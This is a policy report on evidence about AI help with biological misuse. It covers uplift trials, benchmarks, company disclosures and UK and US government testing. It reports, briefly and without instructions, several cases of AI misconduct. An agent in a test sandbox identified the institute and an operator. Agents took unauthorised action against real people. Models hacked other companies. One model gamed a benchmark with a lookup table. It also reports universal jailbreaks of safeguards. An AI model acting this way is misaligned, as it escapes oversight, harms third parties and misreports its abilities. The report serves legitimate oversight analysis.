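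Only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Counting only them raises the success rate for the practical part from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29). The second figure is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice from the models explains much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift.

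An invented example shows how quickly this could change. Suppose a job requires ten correct decisions in a row. If a model's advice is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who follows it gets through all ten about 11 per cent of the time. If the advice is right 95 per cent of the time, that rises to about 60 per cent. A moderate improvement in advice can therefore make someone much more likely to finish, provided they can also do the hands-on work.

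Newer models still struggle with long plans, however. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether a model can design a complete procedure for copying and joining DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent overall and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks that required a full protocol. It made errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check but that a novice is least likely to catch. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge.

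The practical barrier may also be lower than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from experience, rather than from an experiment, that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this because more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep cells growing, which surprised the researchers. Automation could lower the barrier further. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. However, people built and stocked the laboratory and fixed some of its faults, and nobody has shown that a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

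### How independent were these studies?

The studies differ a good deal in how far they depended on AI companies.

| Study | Who paid | Who supplied the models | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's planning exercise | RAND, from gifts and its own income | AI companies and industry partners | RAND's own reviewers |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | No funder named | Nobody: it reviewed published studies | No outside body named |
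| National Academies | National Academy of Sciences, US Defense Department and Army Research Office | Nobody: it reviewed published research | The National Academies |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Unclear | AI companies, through commercial models | Unclear |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unclear; the researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio | AI companies, through a shared study platform | Unclear |
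| Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | An advisory board with two funders' representatives on it |

Of the outside groups, RAND and the National Academies are the most independent of their funders. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, and the National Academies print a notice that their conclusions do not necessarily reflect the sponsors' views. RAND's result is also more believable because it went against the warnings its own president, Jason Matheny, had given the Senate.

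The Active Site trial had closer ties to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, helped pay for it and had one of the ten or so seats on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and three other technology companies helped with its design or running. A finding that AI gives novices little help would suit all of them. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, kept the judges blind and published their code, which left very little room for anyone to tilt the result.

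The trial relied on the companies most for access to the models. Participants used versions without safety classifiers, which presumably required the companies' help. If the companies had refused, the trial would have partly measured their safeguards, as RAND's did.

The supply of experts is also small. Gryphon Scientific provided 18 of RAND's 45 attackers, wrote the tasks for OpenAI's study and took part in the Claude 3 test. Deloitte bought the firm in April 2024, then graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker confirmation than if separate groups had done the work.

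### Which evidence suits which decision?

A legislator deciding when developers must test a model more deeply, or have safeguards ready before release, should give more weight to benchmarks. They are quick enough to run before a launch, whereas the laboratory result arrived six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already on sale. Benchmarks may signal danger too early, but that would mostly lead to extra testing and some inconvenience for legitimate users.

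Laboratory evidence matters more for the claim that novices can now make biological weapons, and for any measure justified only if that claim is true, such as cutting most of the public off from advanced help with biology. On that question, the Active Site trial outweighs any number of test scores because it measured what people managed to do. But it doesn't support relaxing the safeguards on a 2026 model, because it was too small to rule out a worrying effect even from 2025 models, and it didn't test experts or the purchase of materials.

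The obvious remedy is another trial with current models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, estimates that the first trial cost $1.9 million. It estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both biology benchmarks. Time was the harder constraint, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. METR thinks later trials could go faster, and suggests that AI companies could pool the money or that government institutes could run them. UK AISI has already run its own laboratory studies.

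## Did dependence on company results change what governments concluded?

Relying on AI companies' own test results has affected when officials learn about possible biological misuse and how well they can check it. It is harder to show that this reliance changed what governments concluded, because nobody knows what they would have decided with their own evidence.

Dependence on company results could influence governments' conclusions in four ways. Companies could affect which dangers governments consider, because dangers with published test results are easier to notice. Governments could accept a company's own definition of how much danger is too much. Companies could control when officials learn of a finding, because they choose when to disclose it. Finally, governments could have to accept a company's conclusion because nobody else holds the evidence needed to contradict it.

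### Chatbots and specialised biology models

Frontier developers usually publish biological test results, but developers of specialised biological models often release them without basic safety assessments. Researchers from six universities, including Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, warned of this earlier in 2026, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Such models can forecast how pathogens evolve and help design viral genomes. In August a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus.

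Public debate has focused on the frontier companies, but a RAND report published in August called for protecting biological tools and datasets as well. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, was more worried about open-source tools, including those from universities, than about drug companies' own tools, which outsiders cannot freely use. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reported that she also thought AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

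Company publishing is only one possible reason for this emphasis. Anyone can use a chatbot, while using a specialised model usually takes some training, so legislators had reason to examine chatbots first. Concern about AI and biology also predated the company results. RAND's president raised it in the Senate four months before Amodei described Anthropic's first study. A presidential order also led to the National Academies' report on specialised models, so the federal government had not overlooked them.

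It is still plausible that company results influenced which risks governments focused on. To show that the danger was growing, California's working group quoted the companies that had published relevant material. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, released a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI already made a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would do so within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would help less skilled actors and states. Companies also test most for help to the less skilled, but the experts could have reached that view on their own.

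### Whose threshold counts

On 6 October 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement. Three days later, in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) wrote that the accord asks companies for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but leaves them largely responsible for deciding what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

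If that description is right, the US government has let each company use its own threshold, which goes further than borrowing one company's. Because those thresholds differ, two signatories could reach different decisions about equally capable models and both comply with the agreement. Either could also change its threshold the following month.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict an advanced model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", CFO Dive reports. This would move the decision to the government, and officials would set the threshold for acting. But they could not tell from that phrase what to measure, and they would still need a source of evidence about the model.

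### Five cases that only Anthropic could see

The best case for studying whether company results affected when governments reached conclusions, and what they concluded, involves records of real use rather than test scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, includes five cases of researchers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which a private company had publicly shared such evidence about its own platform.

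| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Possible peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, with the work planned for a military institute | Safeguards blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research materials | Vaccines and treatments |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Older, weaker models helped for weeks with planning, data analysis and writing | Spotting dangerous natural strains early |
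| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Weakened viruses |
| A collection of animal venom toxins and a system for optimising them | Helped, largely unimpeded by safeguards | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped, largely unimpeded, and co-wrote deliberately vague progress reports | Medicines |

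All five cases involved people in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service, or intermediaries who hid where requests came from. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions. It described the people involved as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, but said the cases were not evidence that Claude was about to enable an attack.

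These are selected examples, and the background rate is vague. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses, but Anthropic did not say how many.

### When officials found out

Anthropic discovered or shut down four of the five cases in May 2026 and gave no date for the smallpox-family case. The public therefore learned of most of them about four months later. Some officials knew sooner, since Anthropic shared its chikungunya findings with government authorities in May. For the other four cases, Anthropic says only, in a general statement about the whole report, that it passed intelligence to authorities "where appropriate", which it decided itself.

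Anthropic may have had good reasons for the delay. The operator behind the chikungunya requests returned within days of being banned, and Anthropic learned more by examining what happened next. It had also published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025, so collecting cases into one report was its normal practice. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. Neither fact shows that Anthropic chose the date for effect.

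Whatever the motive, legislators worked without the information in the meantime. Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican on AI, released a proposed package of AI regulations in June, when Anthropic knew of at least four of the cases and the public knew of none. It is unclear whether the cases would have changed his proposals, but legislators cannot ask about incidents they have not heard of. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that no US law required Anthropic to publish its report.

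### How the finding grew in the retelling

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* kept the word "possible" in its headline. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* and Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* left out that qualifier, and the Examiner article said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

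Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence under President Obama who had reviewed the report before its release, made the strongest claim. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic's own head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research.

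Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that outsiders could not determine whether, or how, the work was related to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want the researchers' publication records, their institutions' affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country had such a programme. He added that the US military also studies infectious diseases, to protect its troops. Evading Anthropic's controls might be a sign of secrecy, or the scientists might just have wanted the best tool.

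Several accounts of the misuse also gave Anthropic's safeguards too much credit by saying that the company had "blocked" it, a mistake anyone could correct by reading the report. Anthropic banned users, but often only after they had received help. Its safeguards did not stop the smallpox-family application, and the two toxin projects went largely unimpeded "by design", because Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons.

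Nobody outside Anthropic could correct a mistake in the report itself. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude's help in the bird flu case was limited and mostly clerical. That sounds reasonable for older models, but it covers thousands of messages that no outsider has published or publicly reviewed. Koblentz could challenge the interpretation because he knows how military laboratories and disease research work, but he could not check whether Anthropic had described the conversations fairly or picked representative ones.

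Anthropic also concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, and it already ran such a programme. The conclusion may well be correct, and Weber independently favoured limiting access to trusted researchers, but a government that adopts it will be accepting the company's policy as well as its evidence.

Lawmakers used the disclosure to argue against this dependence. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the country was counting on AI companies "to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", Common Dreams reported. His earlier requests for evidence had achieved little. In August he had led 21 members of Congress in asking Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies, and they complained that it had not released the logs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information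 from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). The group made a similar demand of OpenAI. Both companies provided some information, but neither met the standard he had asked for, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

### The appeal to the Security Council

On 23 September, 13 days after the disclosure, Amodei addressed the UN Security Council by video. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Amodei asked countries to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted them to find ways to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing.

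There is no direct evidence that the five cases led to the appeal, though Panjabi mentioned the two together in October. Amodei had been warning about biological weapons since 2023, and in Stanciuc's account he supported his case by saying that Anthropic tests every model for dangerous abilities and publishes its risk reports. The disclosure probably made his audience more receptive, but there is no direct evidence of that either.

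The British and American governments drew opposite conclusions from what AI company leaders told the UN Security Council. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the leaders that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. In reply, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Yoshua Bengio, who does not sell a frontier model, also cited the companies' admissions of catastrophic risk when he called for a licensing system.

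Company warnings helped set the Council's agenda, but they did not determine what governments wanted to do. Britain and the United States disagreed about regulation and about competition with China, and no biological test would have settled either question.

### Panjabi's triggers

Panjabi thinks the larger problem is that governments had not agreed in advance which finding should set off which action. His example is from one night in 2023, when the White House Situation Room told him that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal a possible pandemic, and records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases.

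A trigger agreed beforehand protects against two mistakes, ignoring a real emergency and escalating a false one. Panjabi sees no such agreement for AI. Bill Gates had warned in September that AI crossed several thresholds in 2026, including one for the ability to support biological attacks. Panjabi agrees that a line was crossed, but writes that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should. He proposes three triggers:

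- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. Watching for this requires independent red teaming before release, in place of voluntary disclosures.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory. This requires ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools.
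- Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The response would be wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. A Senate bill on screening has not moved since January.

His diagnosis is stronger than his list. Independent red teaming and tracing are mostly ways of noticing that a trigger has occurred. They do not tell an official what to do next, as the Cambodian plan did, when confirmed spread would have meant committing billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. "Substantially" also needs a number. In the Active Site trial, the success rate at growing cells was 13.5 percentage points higher among novices with AI models. A trigger set at a 10-point gain would have fired and one set at 20 points would not, and with no number in advance, each side can claim that the result supports it. (Even the 10-point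 version would need a rule about chance.)

In the Cambodian case, Panjabi's team could also check the alarm against hospital data whose owners had no stake in the answer. The nearest equivalent for AI misuse is the companies' own logs.

Companies had done some of this planning. Anthropic wrote down in advance how much uplift it would accept from Claude Opus 4 and which protections it would apply above that level, then applied them when the result came close. A government without its own threshold for action has little choice but to use the company's, so the lack of a government plan helps explain why company thresholds became the standard.

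### The case for relying on the companies

Officials had some reason to trust company results, because many of the findings went against the interests of the companies that published them. Owens reported that by August 2026 Anthropic was keeping protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model, although drug developers would presumably pay for them. The September report also contains embarrassing admissions, including that Claude had written much of the software the banned operator used to send refused biology questions to more permissive models.

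In June 2026 Amodei also proposed mandatory third-party testing, including for biological weapons, and said the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. A company that wanted to remain the only source of evidence would be unlikely to ask for this, even if such a rule would also suit a large developer.

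Outside experts took part at several stages. Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning trial, SecureBio tested OpenAI's models, and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the misuse report along with Weber. Their involvement helps guard against carelessness, but it is less effective against selective reporting because the company chose the reviewers and what to put in the report.

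The best argument for relying on company results is that waiting for independent proof has its own risk. The Active Site trial reported nine months after Anthropic added its protections to Opus 4, and it could not rule out a worrying effect. A government that had insisted on independent proof before supporting any precautions would have waited those nine months and still not had it. Unnecessary precautions would mainly lead to refused questions and delayed research, and a company can lift them, but nobody can reverse an epidemic.

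This argument justifies acting on a company's warning but not relaxing because of a company's reassurance, since the cautious choice in that case is to wait for a second opinion.

### Has a government ever disagreed?

The clearest public example of a government overriding a company's judgement of its own model concerns hacking, not biology. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which essentially forced them offline. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reported that Amazon had told the government about a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought Amazon's report had prompted the controls and disputed how serious the issue was.

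The episode shows that a government can act against a company's assessment. But the evidence apparently came from another company, and the department gave no public explanation, so outsiders knew even less about the government's reasoning than they usually know about Anthropic's. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to ask the department what risk it had seen and what analysis it had done.

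Governments have argued more often over what to do about the companies' biology findings than over whether they were right. California's working group repeated the findings. Kratsios rejected global governance, but he did not dispute any test result in the remarks that Borenstein and Peltz quote.

Agreement of this kind is weak confirmation of a company's results. Officials have little reason to contest a company that says its model may be dangerous and adds safeguards, so their silence about a warning is to be expected. Their silence about a reassuring result is harder to interpret. They may have checked and agreed, objected in private under a confidentiality agreement, or had no way to tell whether the result was right. The public could know which only if the government ran its own tests and published the results, including those that differed from the company's.

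## How did the UK institute build its own biological testing?

Britain began building its own tests in November 2023, when it opened UK AISI. Two years later, the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. It also had its own biology questions, expert scores to compare with the models' scores, and laboratory studies. Officials could therefore check a company's biology results against the institute's own evidence. The public has seen only part of this evidence, and the main results did not name the models.

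### What the institute had to acquire

UK AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, as well as leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. Its leadership has since changed. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then director, wrote that he had joined only a few months earlier. By October 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist in 2024, was by then co-founder of an organisation called Resolution, according to the witness list for the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's hearing *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

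The science and technology department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The money must cover hacking, loss of control and several other subjects as well as biology, and inflation will reduce what a flat budget buys. The budget is still large compared with the cost of a biology study. METR estimated that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is 2 or 3 per cent of one year's budget.

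The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry, and had people with PhDs or equivalent experience answer them for comparison. It also built longer tasks in which a model writes a protocol (step-by-step instructions for laboratory work), and tests in which the model has to work out from a photograph what has gone wrong.

The government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes the institute's close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. These links are probably more useful in biology than in most subjects because outside researchers face legal risks.

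Secure computing has caused the institute the most trouble. It tests AI agents, which can use tools and act on their own, inside isolated computer environments. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one such environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. Later, during a routine hacking test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament about the institute's incident in September, along with others at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute described its security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that work remained. The test did not involve biology, but a government that does its own testing takes on some of the developers' risks.

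### Two years of tests in one report

UK AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, in a post covering biology, chemistry, hacking, agents and safeguards. It did not name the models and called the post a snapshot. Later that year it explained how it wrote its questions and longer tasks. It also tested two named models jointly with its American counterpart.

Until December 2025, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

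| Test | Experts' score | First models to pass | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above the experts, or about 61% |
| Biology troubleshooting, in text | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above the experts, or about 83% |
| Writing protocols | No expert score; 5 out of 10 is the lowest feasible score | Late 2024 | Feasible protocols for a range of tasks |
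| Troubleshooting from images | 42, 48 and 64% on three tasks | Mid-2025 | Above the experts |

The dates in the table are approximate because the institute plotted its results by each model's release date and sometimes tested a later version. Even so, using private questions, it found expert-level troubleshooting in models from mid-2024. SecureBio's virology test appeared in April 2025, so if the institute ran its tests promptly, British officials knew about this ability well before the public did.

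AI models grade the protocols, which is a weakness, so the institute checked some of the highly technical grading by trying selected protocols in a laboratory. It also found that models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA design from online databases but struggled to assemble the whole design correctly.

### Nearly five times as likely?

The institute's most widely reported finding comes from a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the bottom of that range is a large effect, so chance is a much less plausible explanation here than in OpenAI's study of GPT-4.

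Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models make success "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7-fold increase is in the odds, which are the ratio of successes to failures. If 30 people in 100 succeed without a model, the odds are 30 to 70. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 67 successes in 100, which is only 2.2 times as many. The gap between the two multiples depends on how often people succeed without a model.

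| Feasible protocols per 100, internet only | Per 100 with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 67 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 82 | 1.6 |

"Nearly five times as likely" is about right only if hardly anyone in the internet group, who worked without a model, succeeded. The institute did not give that group's success rate.

It did not give the number of participants either. In a simple comparison, a 95 per cent interval this narrow requires at least about 130 protocols in each group, though there could have been fewer participants because each may have written several protocols. The study was still probably much bigger than Anthropic's planning trial.

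The institute published no numbers for practical work. It wrote that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Judging whether the model helped requires knowing how novices did without one. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because a determined participant might both ask more questions and do better work.

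Two months later, the Active Site trial, the largest outside trial, found no significant difference in its main outcome and no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. The institute's tasks may have been easier, or its participants may have had more help, but the public can't tell from what it has published. The institute said it aimed to release more of this research, but none had appeared among its posts by late October 2026.

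### Testing the safeguards

The institute also tries to get past the companies' protections. It found "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. These became harder to find, at least for biology on the best-defended models. Finding one took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute expected a novice to need far longer on the later model.

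This result supports the companies' claim that their biological safeguards have improved, and it comes from people who were trying to break them. However, a specialist could still get past them in about a working day. The institute did not measure in this test whether the models' answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them, so the result does not prove that the models are dangerous.

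According to Beaumont, the institute's joint biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 uncovered dozens of weaknesses. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to find one may therefore become a less useful measure of protection.

### What the report leaves out

The Trends Report names no models or companies, because the institute wanted to illustrate trends, not rank developers. It also withholds its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That is a sound reason, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of novices, the internet group's results or the outcomes of the laboratory studies. Outside reviewers found similar gaps in system cards. The institute does give the experts' scores, the size of its question sets and the number of runs (usually ten for each task),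 which some companies had left out.

Its figures may also be too low, because the institute often can't give a model further training, doesn't let it use as much computing power as possible, and doesn't always build special tools for it. In the institute's hacking tests, two weeks of concentrated work on drawing out one model's abilities raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers also have little time before a release. SecureBio, which tested only biology, had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

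### More about hacking than biology

In 2026 the institute published at least four assessments of how well named models can hack, covering Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). By late October it had published two posts under its chemistry and biology heading, both on 26 October, and neither measured how much a chatbot helps a novice.

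One of the institute's tests, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), developed with SecureBio, measured how well AI agents could copy specialised biology tools. Four agents had to rebuild selected functions of three published tools, using either the tool's paper or just its abstract. They had 12 hours, one graphics processor and the original training data, but no internet. They had three attempts at each, and the score was a percentage of the original tool's performance.

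All four agents roughly matched the simplest tool, which is closed-source. On the second most complex, a protein-design tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent when given the full paper and 101 per cent when given only the abstract. None of the agents clearly reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent on that tool, but by returning known protein structures from a lookup table instead of building a working model. Opus 5's best real attempt reached 60 per cent, and its designs were much less varied than the original tool's.

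An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. Publishing a paper but withholding its code to prevent misuse may therefore give less protection than expected, at least for simpler tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues caution that the scores above 100 came from agents optimising for one measure. They also found moderate evidence that agents had memorised parts of the public tools during training.

The other study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), tested leaving virus data out of training as a safeguard for open-weight models. It compared protein models of different sizes trained with and without that data. Leaving the data out made models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected other tasks, and the effect grew with model size. But much of the loss came from one family of viruses,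 and further training on the missing data restored performance for less than $100 of computing, even in the largest model.

This finding qualifies one that the institute helped to announce a year earlier. In August 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) publicised a joint study of filtering in language models. Stephen Casper of UK AISI said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Filtering held up far better than other methods in that study, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing it would also cost less than $100 for someone with the skill and a suitable dataset.

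Biological detail is more sensitive than most, which partly explains why less is published about biological testing than about hacking. Publishing a hacking result also has a more immediate use, because defenders can repair software once they know about a weakness. But testers can name a model while keeping their methods secret. SecureBio published its biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model's release, including a finding that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests on one sensitive test. The British institute could presumably publish similar detail if it and the developers were willing.

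### Access on other people's terms

UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. It depends on agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft, but these agreements don't give it a right to access their models. UK AISI describes its work as testing leading systems before release and collaborating with the companies to make them safer. These two jobs conflict somewhat, because companies have more reason to cooperate with a tester who helps them privately, but that tester may hesitate to criticise them in public.

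In September 2026 the obstacle was reportedly a request from the White House, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Both companies released the models on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and noted that it was Anthropic's second such case in a month. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

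By 11 October the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give the institute early access to their models. The institute could still test the models released in September, but it was too late for developers to fix any problems it found before those models became public.

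After the institute tests a model, its chemistry and biology team shares the findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). When a developer quotes those findings in a system card, readers see only what the developer chose to quote unless the institute publishes its own account.

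The British government is also taking more help from the companies. In October 2026 it announced a separate lab to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in computing, model credits and access. The lab's announced work does not include judging whether models are safe, so the arrangement doesn't compromise the institute's tests. But ministers might be slower to publicly criticize two companies that supply up to two-thirds of the lab's resources.

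### Has it ever disagreed with a company?

No published UK AISI result appears to contradict a company's biological rating of a named model. This is weak evidence that the institute and the companies agree, because the Trends Report doesn't name the models it covers and so couldn't have shown a disagreement.

The institute has come closer to contradicting developers about safeguards. Its jailbreaks showed that companies' protections on released models could fail. The filtering study also weakens an argument for releasing biology models openly. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify such releases, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Neither finding shows that a company gave its model the wrong danger rating.

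The institute broadly supports the companies' warnings about what models can do, and its trial of written protocols goes further than Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that it could not rule out a need for stronger protections. But some of the institute's work still relies on the companies' definitions of danger, because it assesses models against the developers' own risk thresholds. It could find that a company had misapplied a threshold and still have no official British threshold to offer instead.

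A private disagreement between UK AISI and a company might never become public or change anything. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, points out that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when government and company assessments differ. If UK AISI decided that a model Anthropic had placed below CB-2 belonged above it, Anthropic could still release the model.

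## What happened to US federal testing?

By May 2026 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it appears to have published results on practical biology for only two models, both in 2024. In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports on AI models. By November it had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. The federal government may know a good deal about what AI can do in biology, but Congress and the public have seen very little of that information.

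### What the 2024 tests measured

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), test their new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had tested one model from each company alongside UK AISI: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the companies received the findings before release. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from the public both times, so all the published biology findings came from US AISI.

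US AISI tested Claude on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It used five of the benchmark's eight question sets, totaling 1,166 questions, and compared Claude with PhD-level experts. It repeated the test for o1 with help from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

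| Subject of the questions | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with software tools | 600 | Slightly better | Somewhat weaker |
| Copying and joining DNA, with software tools | 33 | Weaker | Weaker, but level when allowed 20 attempts |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
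| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

Elicitation affected the scores. Both models did much better on the sequence questions once US AISI gave them a programming tool with biology software. On the questions about copying and joining DNA, o1 fell short of the experts when it answered once, but matched them when the testers took its most common answer from 20 attempts. But that set has only 33 questions, so a score near 50 per cent could easily be 17 points too high or too low.

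US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379, and a mistake that small might not matter much in practice.

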